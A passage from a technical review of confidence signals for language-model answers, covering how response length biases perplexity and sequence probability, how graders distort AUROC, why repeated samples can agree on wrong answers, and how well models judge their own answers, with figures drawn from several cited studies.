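The gains mostly matched how each measure changed with length. In mathematics, sequence probability already changed in the right direction and gained nothing, while perplexity changed in the wrong direction and gained 0.09. On Finnish–English translation with Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity had almost no trend with length and its ratio stayed at 0.52, while sequence probability had a steep trend and its ratio rose from 0.19 to 0.47. A measure of how similarly repeated samples are worded, which depends much less on length, gained almost nothing in translation.

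Length biased most of these signals but did not reverse them. Even before the correction, the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B did better than random rejection on all ten datasets. The clearest failure was the sequence probability of another model, EuroLLM 9B, on Finnish–English translation. Longer translations scored higher on XComet, another automatic quality score (a slope of +0.17), but were much more uncertain according to sequence probability (+0.46). This conflict nearly cancelled the rest of the signal's useful information, and its ratio was −0.03. The correction raised it to 0.26.

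### Reversed perplexity on long responses

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* reports a case in which perplexity, used as a confidence signal, did rank wrong answers above right ones. The study compares 46 uncertainty measures on four tasks. One task, RAGTruth, gives the model source material and asks for a summary, an answer to a question or a text based on structured data. The responses average 194 tokens. Human annotators marked every passage that the source contradicted or did not support, and a response counted as wrong if it had any marked passage.

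The annotators had worked on existing responses, so the researchers could not generate new ones without losing the labels. They instead ran each response through the model that had produced it and recorded the probability of every token. These are the AUROCs, with "token count" treating a longer response as more uncertain:

| Signal | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
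| Perplexity | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Sequence probability | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Token count | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

For both Llama models, unsupported responses tended to have lower perplexity than supported ones. Each model gave 1,959 responses, of which 1,207 were wrong for the 7B model and 1,110 for the 13B model, so the AUROC of an uninformative signal would have a standard error of about 0.013. The observed AUROCs of 0.41 and 0.35 are more than six and more than eleven standard errors below 0.5, respectively, so chance does not explain them.

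The largest reversal in perplexity came from NonExistentRefusal, a different task with questions about things that do not exist. A response is correct if the model declines to accept the premise. For Llama-2-13B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.25, compared with 0.76 for sequence probability and 0.87 for token count. The wrong responses were therefore usually longer than the correct refusals, and more predictable per token. A language model judged whether each response was correct.

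These models are old, as Llama 2 and Mistral-7B both came out in 2023. The study had to use them because RAGTruth's labels apply only to specific responses from specific models.

*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o mini, in systems where several copies of a model work together. In one of these, called Debate, each copy answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own. The researchers tested each model in two such systems on five benchmarks, with 200 questions per benchmark, and computed the signals from the final output. Perplexity had a lower AUROC than sequence probability in 19 of the 20 combinations of model, system and benchmark. Perplexity's AUROC was below 0.5 in five combinations, and sequence probability's was below 0.5 in two.

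With 200 questions, most of those five values are too close to 0.5 to count as reversals. The exception is Llama 4 Scout in Debate on GSM-Hard, a set of mathematics problems with large numbers, where perplexity had an AUROC of 0.36 and sequence probability 0.48. Even if only a quarter of the answers were wrong, the standard error would be about 0.05, so 0.36 would be about three standard errors below 0.5. This is good evidence of a reversal, but it is weaker than the RAGTruth result because it was picked from 20 combinations. GSM-Hard grading required an exact match with the reference, so a lenient or confused grader is an unlikely cause.

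### Does length explain the reversal?

Response length is a plausible cause of the reversal on RAGTruth. For Llama-2-13B, the share of responses with unsupported content rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. If perplexity also falls with length, as Vashurin and colleagues found for other models, the wrong responses will tend to look more confident. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* does not draw this conclusion, and its discussion of length groups does not cover perplexity. The explanation is therefore an inference, but the study's other results allow an indirect test.

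The first test compares the four tasks. Sequence probability and perplexity use the same token probabilities and differ only in how they treat length. If length explains the gap between their AUROCs, the gap should be large where length predicts errors and disappear where it does not. On LongWiki, which asks for long factual texts, nearly all responses from Llama-2-13B reached the 256-token limit. Token count had an AUROC of 0.50 there, no better than chance, and both signals had an AUROC of 0.59. On NonExistentRefusal, token count had an AUROC of 0.87 for the same model, and the gap was 0.51. Across all 12 combinations of task and model, the correlation between the AUROC of token count and the size of the gap is 0.96.

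This explains why the two signals disagree, but it doesn't show that perplexity's AUROC would rise to 0.5 if all responses had the same length. Testing that requires comparing responses of similar length. The study did this for sequence probability by sorting the RAGTruth responses by length into five groups of roughly equal size and computing the AUROC within each group. The results for both Llama models were near or below chance.

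These results also apply to perplexity, because perplexity and sequence probability rank responses of about the same length in almost the same order. If sequence probability is near chance within a length group, perplexity must be near chance there too. This suggests that much of the reversal comes from comparing responses of different lengths. But some of it may remain within the groups, since the results there are "near or below chance", and responses in the same group still vary somewhat in length.

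Mistral-7B's longer responses were also more often wrong, with a token-count AUROC of 0.70, but its perplexity stayed above chance at 0.56. Length alone is therefore not enough to reverse the ranking. Within the five length groups, Mistral's sequence probability had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75, so its token probabilities carried information about which responses were supported, apparently enough to outweigh the misleading effect of length. The Llama models' token probabilities carried little of this information, and length determined how their responses were ranked.

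The mix of tasks is another possible cause. RAGTruth combines summaries, answers and texts written from structured data. If one kind of text is both easier to predict and more often wrong, perplexity could look reversed overall without being reversed within any of the three, as in the two-domain example. Length would then partly reflect the kind of text. The same caution applies to NonExistentRefusal, where refusals differ from invented descriptions in much more than length. Computing perplexity separately for each kind of text, and for each length group within it, would show whether the mix is the cause.

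Copying may also contribute in the Debate system. An agent that has read the other agents' solutions can repeat them, and repeated text is highly predictable whether or not it is right. Li and colleagues found that sequence probability became much more useful when they averaged its logarithm over every agent's response in every round. For Llama 4 Scout on GSM-Hard, the AUROC rose from 0.48 for the final output to 0.64 for the average. This improvement fits the copying explanation because the average includes first-round responses, which the agents wrote before seeing each other's work, although averaging many responses also reduces noise.

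### When the grader also depends on length

In all these cases, length was related to whether the response was really wrong. The grader can also make length appear related to errors when it is not. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) analyzed what happens when the confidence signal and the grader both depend on length.

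Many studies grade answers by how much their wording overlaps with a reference answer. One common measure, ROUGE-L F1, combines two shares: how much of the reference appears in the answer (recall), and how much of the answer appears in the reference (precision). Suppose the reference is "Thomas Jefferson" and the model writes "The third president of the United States was Thomas Jefferson". Recall is 2/2, but precision is only 2/10, and F1 is

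2 × (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 + 1) = 0.33

Studies often require 0.5, so the grader would mark this correct answer as wrong. The two-word answer "Thomas Jefferson" would score 1.

Santilli and colleagues prove that grading errors related to the signal, unlike random ones, can push the AUROC in either direction.

As an extreme example, suppose a model gives 100 answers whose correctness is unrelated to their length. The grader rejects every long answer.

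| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25, marked right | 25, marked wrong |
| Wrong | 25, marked wrong | 25, marked wrong |

A signal that gives all short answers the same high confidence and all long answers the same low confidence has a true AUROC of 0.5. But every answer marked right is short, while 50 of the 75 marked wrong are long, so the measured AUROC is 0.83, counting ties as half. A signal that gives long answers the higher confidence would get 0.17. Both signals are useless, but the first appears to work well and the second appears strongly reversed.

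Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect in real evaluations, using eight uncertainty measures, seven graders, four models and four question-answering datasets. They asked the models to answer in a brief but complete sentence. The ranking of the uncertainty measures changed with the grader. Counting tokens or characters was competitive with the real uncertainty measures when the grader relied on word overlap or the similarity of text embeddings, but it came last when a language model judged the answers, so much of the apparent value of length in these datasets came from the graders.

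To find out which graders to trust, the researchers had four people assess each of 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed most with the human assessors, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. Recall does not penalize extra words, but it would accept a response that lists several wrong answers along with the right one. The researchers recommend language models as judges but warn that the judge and the confidence signal may share errors if both come from the same model.

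A perplexity reversal found with an overlap-based grader on answers of varying length therefore needs to be checked with a second grader before it is taken seriously. The RAGTruth result does not have this weakness to the same degree, because people marked the unsupported passages by hand. Longer responses on RAGTruth really do contain unsupported claims more often.

The choice of quality score can also affect how much a correction appears to help. In the translation tests by Vashurin and colleagues, removing the length trend improved sequence probability by 0.09 under one quality score and by 0.18 under another. EuroLLM's failure on Finnish–English translation was also less severe under COMET, where sequence probability had a ratio of 0.16, than under XComet, where the ratio was −0.03. Length and quality were almost unrelated under COMET in that test.

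### The dispute over dividing by length

Researchers disagree about whether a confidence signal should divide an answer's log-probability by its length. Supporters argue that a polite introduction doesn't make an answer less true, even though the extra tokens lower its sequence probability. Without the division, sequence probability mostly reflects length when responses vary widely in length, and a threshold that suits one-word answers would reject almost every paragraph.

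One objection is that the average dilutes the tokens that matter. In more than half of the RAGTruth responses that counted as wrong, unsupported passages made up less than a tenth of the tokens. Even if the model assigned low probabilities throughout those passages, the rest of the response would dominate the average. Averaging over a long chain of reasoning raises the same problem on a larger scale.

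Another objection to dividing by length is that a longer response gives the model more opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose each sentence has a 5% chance of containing an unsupported claim, independently of the others. The chance that a response contains at least one is then 23% for five sentences and 64% for 20. If a single unsupported claim makes the whole response wrong, as on RAGTruth, confidence ought to fall with length. Sequence probability does fall with length because it multiplies over all tokens, but dividing by length removes this property.

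Sequence probability did better than perplexity in most direct comparisons, including for all three models on RAGTruth and in nearly every combination that Li and colleagues tested. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* recommends it to users who have access to token probabilities, as a strong baseline that takes little computation. In translation, however, perplexity often did better. On all eight datasets that Vashurin and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity had the higher ratio under MetricX, by a wide margin on most.

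But a high AUROC for sequence probability can simply reflect a difference in length, which anyone could measure by counting tokens. On RAGTruth, token count beat sequence probability for both Llama models. The results within length groups separate the two contributions:

| Model | Sequence probability, all responses | Sequence probability, within length groups |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.53 | near or below chance |
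| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.63 | near or below chance |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.76 | 0.64 to 0.75 |

The average AUROC of token count fell to between 0.54 and 0.57 within the groups, which confirms that the grouping removed most of the effect of length. Sequence probability therefore offered little beyond a rough measure of length for the Llama models, but a good deal more for Mistral. The difference between Llama-2-13B and Mistral is larger than their overall AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.76 suggest, because Llama-2-13B's token probabilities were nearly uninformative once length was fixed.

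With five groups of equal size, at most one in five pairs of a right and a wrong response comes from the same group, so the overall AUROC mostly measures how well a signal orders responses of different lengths. This is the relevant figure for deciding which of many varied responses to check. If long responses are more often wrong, there is no reason to ignore their length. The AUROC within groups shows whether the signal adds information beyond a token count. It matters more when a program compares responses of similar length, or when the relationship between length and error might change. For example, a new instruction to write shorter answers could remove the advantage of a signal that depends on length without making the answers more accurate.

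The correction by Vashurin and colleagues estimates from data how total uncertainty changes with length, whereas dividing by length assumes that it grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The correction can therefore keep as much of the length effect as the graded examples justify. It assumes linear relationships, though more flexible curves gave broadly similar results in translation, better in some cases and worse in others. It also depends on a grader to estimate how quality changes with length. If that grader is unfairly biased toward short answers, the correction will add the same bias to the signal.

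Another approach gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. TokenSAR, one of the 46 measures in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, uses a separate model to estimate each token's importance and takes a weighted average. This would solve the problem in the two-answer example if the filler received almost no weight. On RAGTruth, however, TokenSAR and perplexity both had an AUROC of 0.35 for Llama-2-13B. Either the weights did not emphasize the unsupported claims, or the model had assigned high probabilities to those claims as well. If the second explanation is right, no method of averaging the token probabilities will fix the signal.

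## When repeated samples agree on a wrong answer

Sampling methods largely avoid the effects of wording and length because they compare final answers or their meanings. But they depend on the model's most probable answer being right, and drawing more samples doesn't correct that answer when it is wrong.

### What repeated samples measure

Suppose that a model gives a certain wrong answer to a question with probability 0.6, the right answer with probability 0.3 and another wrong answer with probability 0.1. A single sample is right 30% of the time. A program can also take several samples and return the most common answer, a procedure called *majority voting* or *self-consistency*. On this question, voting makes the result worse (with ties broken at random):

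| Number of samples | Chance that the vote picks the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 15 | about 10% |
| 50 | about 1% |

With five samples, agreement on the winning answer can range from 0.4 to 1. With 50 samples, it is usually within 0.07 of 0.6, and the wrong answer leads by about 30 votes to 15. The extra samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives that answer, but no information about whether it is correct.

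Researchers often sample at a temperature below 1, which favors the most probable tokens and can also increase agreement on a wrong answer. If the answer is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The wrong answer's probability then rises from 0.60 to 0.78, and the right answer's falls from 0.30 to 0.20.

AUROC compares agreement across different questions, so one question on which the samples agree on a wrong answer is not enough to reverse the ranking. A wrong answer with an agreement of 0.6 ranks above a right answer with 0.5 but below one with 0.9. The overall ranking is reversed only if the model tends to be more consistent on the questions it gets wrong than on those it gets right.

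### Errors selected for their consistency

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) report the lowest published scores for a sampling method. They recorded each model's answer at temperature 0, which always picks the most probable token, and then drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 for every wrong answer. They called a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if all 15 samples had the same meaning as that answer. A wrong answer needs a probability of about 0.955 in each sample to have an even chance of meeting this definition.

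Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in nine models of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and the science benchmark SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of larger models' errors. Reasoning before answering also makes errors more consistent, according to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026).

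They then tested semantic entropy separately on the two kinds of error. One test set contained right answers and self-consistent errors, and the other contained right answers and an equal number of inconsistent errors. The last column of the table is calculated from their results, as explained below.

| Model | Benchmark | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, inconsistent errors | Share of self-consistent errors needed for an overall reversal |
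|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SciQ | 0.46 | 0.88 | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.52 | 0.92 | none is enough |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SciQ | 0.48 | 0.82 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.45 | 0.91 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | SciQ | 0.54 | 0.88 | none is enough |
| Qwen2.5 14B | TriviaQA | 0.44 | 0.91 | 88% |
| Mistral-12b | SciQ | 0.36 | 0.82 | 70% |
| Mistral-12b | TriviaQA | 0.45 | 0.91 | 89% |

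Six of the eight values for self-consistent errors are below 0.5. But selection alone can produce values this low, because Tan and colleagues chose errors on which every sample agreed, and the signal under test measures how much samples agree.

Suppose that the entropy came from the same 15 samples as the selection. Every self-consistent error would then have an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value. A right answer could tie with it, if its own samples all agreed, but could never rank above it. Since ties count half,

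AUROC = ½ × (share of right answers whose samples all agree)

The AUROC could not exceed 0.5, however good the signal was on the full set of answers. A value of 0.46 would mean that 92% of the right answers were also unanimous, and 0.36 would mean 73%.

The values of 0.52 and 0.54 show that this limit did not hold exactly. According to the paper's appendix, semantic entropy used 10 samples, while the selection used 15. If the 10 were drawn separately, they would not all agree for some of the self-consistent errors. For example, a wrong answer with probability 0.98 per sample has a 74% chance of appearing in all 15 selection samples, but there is an 18% chance that at least one of 10 new samples gives a different answer. Some versions of semantic entropy also weight answers by their token probabilities, and without rescaling, these versions can give even a unanimous set a value above 0. The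 selection still pushes the AUROC toward 0.5 or below.

The selection also raises the scores for inconsistent errors, because each had at least one differing sample and semantic entropy detects such errors most easily. A monitor would have to detect both consistent and inconsistent errors, so its AUROC would lie between the two values.

If the right answers in both test sets are alike, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

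AUROC(all errors) = s · AUROC(self-consistent) + (1 − s) · AUROC(inconsistent)

Here s is the share of errors that are self-consistent. This holds because every pair contains one right answer and one error, so a share s of the pairs involves a self-consistent error. Setting the result to 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ gives

s = (0.882 − 0.5) / (0.882 − 0.461) = 0.91

For semantic entropy to rank wrong answers above right ones overall, more than 91% of Llama's errors would have to be self-consistent. Mistral-12b on SciQ comes closest to this reversal, but the share would still have to exceed 70%.

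Tests on complete sets of answers show no such reversal. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two 3-billion-parameter models on 200 TriviaQA questions each. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.691 for Llama 3.2 and 0.892 for Qwen2.5. Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.790 also came from complete sets.

Tan and colleagues tested other signals on the same errors. P(True) also fell, but stayed between 0.53 and 0.75. The average log-probability of the tokens, which ranks answers in the same order as perplexity, ranged from 0.46 to 0.63. Selecting errors for self-consistency affects these signals less directly, so their decline is better evidence that such errors look more like right answers. A classifier did better when it used a second model's internal states as well as the original model's.

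### How often strong models repeat their errors

Recent models may have a much higher share of self-consistent errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) measures whether two frontier models keep the same answer when a question changes in form but not in meaning. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, identifies the models as GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and reports that 60% of their errors had a consistency of at least 0.8. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. These unanimous errors make up a little under half of all errors, well below the shares in the table, but consistency across rewordings is not quite the same as agreement among repeated samples.

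The share can come close to 100% on tests that models have almost mastered. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results from five samples per question on the US law school admission test. On one official 77-question test, the frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of questions, and they repeated their few errors in all five samples.

If every error and 95% of right answers are unanimous, the formula for unanimous errors gives agreement an AUROC of 0.475. In practice, agreement no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Although the AUROC is below 0.5, the handful of errors is far too few to establish a reversal.

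Majority voting can raise accuracy while making agreement between samples a poorer guide to the errors that remain. On a larger set of 1,037 LSAT questions, GPT-5's majority vote corrected 18 wrong first answers and changed no right answers to wrong ones. Disagreement between samples could have exposed those 18 errors. After the vote, they count as right answers with less than full agreement, so they rank below the remaining errors that were unanimous.

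### Hard questions and majority voting

On many questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions, a model's most frequent answer is wrong. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from two small models. Voting among samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because voting's losses on individual questions are smaller than its gains. If the right answer is not the most probable one, its probability is below 0.5, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by less than 50 points. If the right answer is the most probable one but has a fairly low probability, voting can raise accuracy by more than 50 points, because it pushes the chance of choosing that answer towards 100%. The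 largest loss in the study was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

These percentages mostly reflect how hard the questions were. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of them, and voting lowers accuracy on almost every question where a wrong answer is the favorite, except those where the model never gives the right answer at all. Whether agreement ranks the questions correctly is a separate matter. Bahuguna grouped them by the share of samples that gave the winning answer:

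| Agreement | Qwen2.5-7B, winning answer correct | Llama-3-8B, winning answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 33.9% of 56 | 30.4% of 79 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 27.7% of 83 | 33.3% of 84 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 52.5% of 59 | 28.6% of 35 |

Llama was 1.8 percentage points less accurate in its highest-agreement group than in its lowest, but the standard error of that difference is about 9 points. Treating each group as one confidence level gives an AUROC of 0.50 for Llama and 0.58 for Qwen. Agreement among Llama's samples therefore seems uninformative about correctness rather than inversely related to it. This is not very surprising, because the model's single-sample accuracy was 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

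Bahuguna also tried to use agreement to reduce the number of samples. A program drew eight samples, accepted the most common answer if its share was at least 75%, and otherwise voted over all 64. The method used 63% as many samples as full voting for Qwen and 71% for Llama, with almost no change in accuracy. But it did not identify the questions on which voting does harm.

A similar program based on token entropy also failed to improve on full voting, because it averaged entropy over all the tokens in a response. Qwen's responses had about 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter. The average was 0.2350 with that letter and 0.2354 without it, so it measured how predictable the explanation was and almost nothing about the answer.

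To avoid this dilution, Bahuguna sampled Qwen again and measured the *answer-token margin*, the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the next most likely letter. A margin of 10 means the model gave the chosen letter about 22,000 times the probability of its nearest rival. Across all questions, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones had a margin above 10. Used as a yes-or-no signal, this threshold has an AUROC of 0.53.

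That small advantage disappeared among samples for the same question. The share above 10 was 1.4 points lower for correct samples, with a confidence interval from 5.0 points lower to 2.2 points higher. The margin therefore helps slightly in deciding which questions' answers to trust, but does not detectably help in choosing between conflicting answers to one question.

Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the median margin was at least 20.4, which means odds of more than 700 million to one for the chosen letter. Bahuguna infers that the explanation already determines the answer by the time the model writes the final letter. That letter would then have a high probability in each sample, even when the samples reach different answers. Measuring agreement between samples detects these differences, which the letter's probability misses.

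The first version of Bahuguna's paper said both programs failed because confidence did not track correctness. The latest version withdraws that explanation because token entropy failed through dilution and the margin does carry some information across questions. It does not explain why agreement failed.

### A larger test of agreement

Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* provides much more data. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a US mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. They wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, 265,000 in total.

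Ding computed the rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was correct, for 12 combinations of model, prompt style and benchmark. All 12 correlations were positive, from 0.20 to 0.59, and remained so when Ding resampled either the participants or the questions. Agreement therefore pointed in the right direction every time, but often only weakly. These are the results on GPQA without step-by-step reasoning, with the two larger models tested on the same questions:

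| Model | Average agreement | Most common answer correct | Results with agreement of at least 0.8 | Wrong among those | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

The largest model's samples agreed with each other most, but it was no more accurate than gpt-4.1-mini. When agreement was at least 0.8, 48% of its answers were wrong, compared with about 65% of its other answers. The model was badly overconfident, but higher agreement was still a weak sign of higher accuracy.

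The participants had not recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. The larger model again had higher agreement (0.89 against 0.82), but both models were 48% accurate. The difference between the two models' correlations was too small to be reliable in this smaller test.

On 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who tested gpt-4.1 found agreement of at least 0.8 among its samples, even though no more than 30% of them were correct. Sampling noise cannot explain errors that recur under different prompts. A few of these errors may be faults in the answer key, which would make agreement look like a less reliable confidence signal than it is.

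Asking gpt-4.1-mini to reason step by step helped somewhat. On GPQA, it raised the accuracy of individual samples by about 7 percentage points and reduced the share of wrong answers at high agreement from 39% to 28%. The correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.38, but the evidence for this was borderline.

Ding also tested three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with 10 samples each. The correlations were again positive, at 0.29 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.74 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.44 for Opus 4.7. Opus had the highest agreement, averaging 0.94, but Sonnet was slightly more accurate. When Sonnet and OpenAI's gpt-4.1 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance given how often each model chose each letter.

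### Agreement on a position in the list

In a multiple-choice test, samples can agree because the model favors a particular position in the list of options. The options are normally in the same order for every sample, so this preference affects all the samples alike.

To measure the effect of answer order, Ding took 48 GPQA questions, with equal numbers of right answers at A, B, C and D, and drew 50 samples in the original order and 50 in each of two random orders. Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling for gpt-4.1-mini, and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1. The confidence intervals for mini overlap, so the size of its drop is uncertain. But mini's most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions, and gpt-4.1's on 56%. Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, whichever answer was placed there.

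Shuffling the options for each sample would keep a model's preference for one position from making it repeat the same answer, but the model could still make the same error in every order. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports a test in which models saw each question eight times with the options rearranged. When a language model chose the same answer all eight times, it was still wrong in 17.8% to 21.5% of cases, depending on the model. For Jev, another type of model, the figure was 37% to 38%. Agreement was again associated with higher accuracy, since answers chosen in all eight orders were correct more often than answers in general.

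### Using agreement to choose a model

A common use of agreement is to save money. A program asks a cheap model several times, accepts its answer if the samples agree and otherwise passes the question to a more expensive model. Ding simulated this with the collected samples:

| Policy | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|
| Always gpt-4.1-nano | 30% |
| Always gpt-4.1-mini | 40% |
| Always gpt-4.1 | 33% |
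| Pass on questions with low agreement | 30% to 36% |
| Pass on questions at random | 30% to 34% |
| Perfect choice of model for every question | 44% |

Agreement did slightly better than random choice, as expected from a signal that is weak but not reversed. But the policy did worse than always using gpt-4.1-mini, at least partly because it sent difficult questions to the more expensive gpt-4.1, which was less accurate.

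Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A program that stopped once a clear majority had formed needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with the same error rate. This works even if the majority is wrong, because more samples would not change the majority answer.

### Does a fixed preference explain the agreement?

The example at the start of this section assumed that a model has fixed preferences among the answers to a question and that each sample is an independent draw from them. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this assumption explains agreement on wrong answers in Ding's data.

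They treated each set of 50 samples from one participant as a run. For each run whose most common answer was wrong, they used the other runs of the same question to estimate the model's accuracy and how often it gave each wrong answer. They then simulated runs of independent samples with those probabilities, kept the ones in which a wrong answer was the most common, and compared their average agreement with that of the real runs.

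On GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the real agreement. For gpt-4.1, agreement averaged about 0.87 in the real wrong runs and about 0.79 in the simulated ones. A stable preference for one wrong answer can therefore explain most of the agreement. On AIME, the simulation reproduced only 59% to 78%, so samples within a run agreed more than fixed preferences would produce. A plausible reason is that participants used different prompts, and each prompt could shift the preferences for a whole run. When Zhang and colleagues allowed preferences to vary between runs, the simulation produced more agreement than the real AIME data showed. They also tested five models with downloadable weights under a single protocol, and fixed preferences reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both benchmarks.

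This supports the simple mechanism but does not explain why a model prefers a wrong answer or why agreement was uninformative for Llama in Bahuguna's test. Across Ding's data, agreement had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85. Models often strongly preferred a wrong answer, but their preference was usually stronger when the answer was right.

### Common misconceptions

The training text is one likely source of these preferences. If many people repeat a false claim, a model trained to predict their writing may give it a high probability. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call such answers *imitative falsehoods* in *TruthfulQA*. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered "You smash a mirror."

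TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. Meyer and colleagues found similar cases in ordinary trivia. In their audit, the wrong answers that every sample agreed on included one about a boxer and another about the origin of the ambulance.

Semantic entropy was a much weaker signal on TruthfulQA than on ordinary questions, but it fell only to about chance, not below it. TruthfulQA is a likely place to see misconceptions reverse the agreement signal, if they can. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 there for Qwen2-7B, and between 0.55 and 0.60 for three other models. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports values of 0.50 to 0.51 on 200 of the questions, using three different models to group the answers by meaning.

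For 40% of Liu's 790 TruthfulQA questions, all ten samples fell into one group, so the entropy was 0 whether the answer was right or wrong. The AUROC within such a set is exactly 0.5. Tan and colleagues instead required unanimity only of the wrong answers, which gave the wrong answers an advantage over the right ones.

The way TruthfulQA was built should also make a reversal more likely, at least for GPT-3. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on that model and discarded those it answered correctly in repeated samples. This left 437 questions, and they wrote another 380 without testing them. The filter removed the consistent right answers that agreement would have ranked highest. Newer models answer differently, so the filter probably affects their results less.

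Agreement would rank wrong answers above right ones only if samples agreed more on misconceptions than on the facts that the model answers correctly. A model that has learned a false claim in the same way as a true one should repeat both about equally often, giving an AUROC near 0.5. The results on TruthfulQA fit this explanation. A reversal could still occur on a question set where most errors are popular misconceptions and most right answers are facts the model barely knows.

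Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* without selecting errors by their consistency. They had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual statements, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence. If this changed the output distribution more than it did for the average right answer, they classed the error as driven by an association with the subject. For example, a model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together.

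These errors made up 16% of the model's wrong answers and mostly concerned well-known subjects. When the model made them, its internal activity looked much the same as when it recalled a true fact. The detection methods that Cheang and colleagues tested had AUROCs of about 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on its other wrong answers.

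## When a model judges its own answer

A model that has learned that Barack Obama was born in Chicago will probably also judge that answer correct when asked. P(True) and stated confidence both depend on this kind of self-judgement, so they reflect the model's false beliefs. They can also be wrong in cases where token probabilities are not.

### The same knowledge, used twice

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, put 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B. They then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether that answer was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones.

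A model that always gives its most probable answer would never reject that answer if the check only compared the same probabilities again. Gemma did reject about a third of its errors, so the check must use some other information. Gemma's earlier stated confidence predicted which wrong answers it would reject, with an AUROC of 0.74, while token probabilities did no better than chance (0.48). The two signals predicted whether an answer was correct about equally well (0.74 and 0.76).

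Gemma was better at catching wrong answers that the researchers supplied, even plausible ones, than at catching its own. This makes sense because the researchers can supply a wrong answer to a question that Gemma can answer correctly, while Gemma's own errors come mostly from questions for which it never learned the answer or learned a false one.

A model also seems to have little special insight into its own reliability. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict, from the question alone, whether each model would answer correctly. The two models predicted Qwen's success about equally well, and the same was true for Llama's.

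Stated confidence has a further weakness, because the model writes it as text and training can reward confident wording. In *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.564, while P(True) and the likelihood of the answer were both near 0.85 for the same answers. The model had useful information about its errors, but its stated confidence reflected little of it. After a user tried to persuade the model, stated confidence did better than likelihood, with an AUROC of 0.729 against 0.630.

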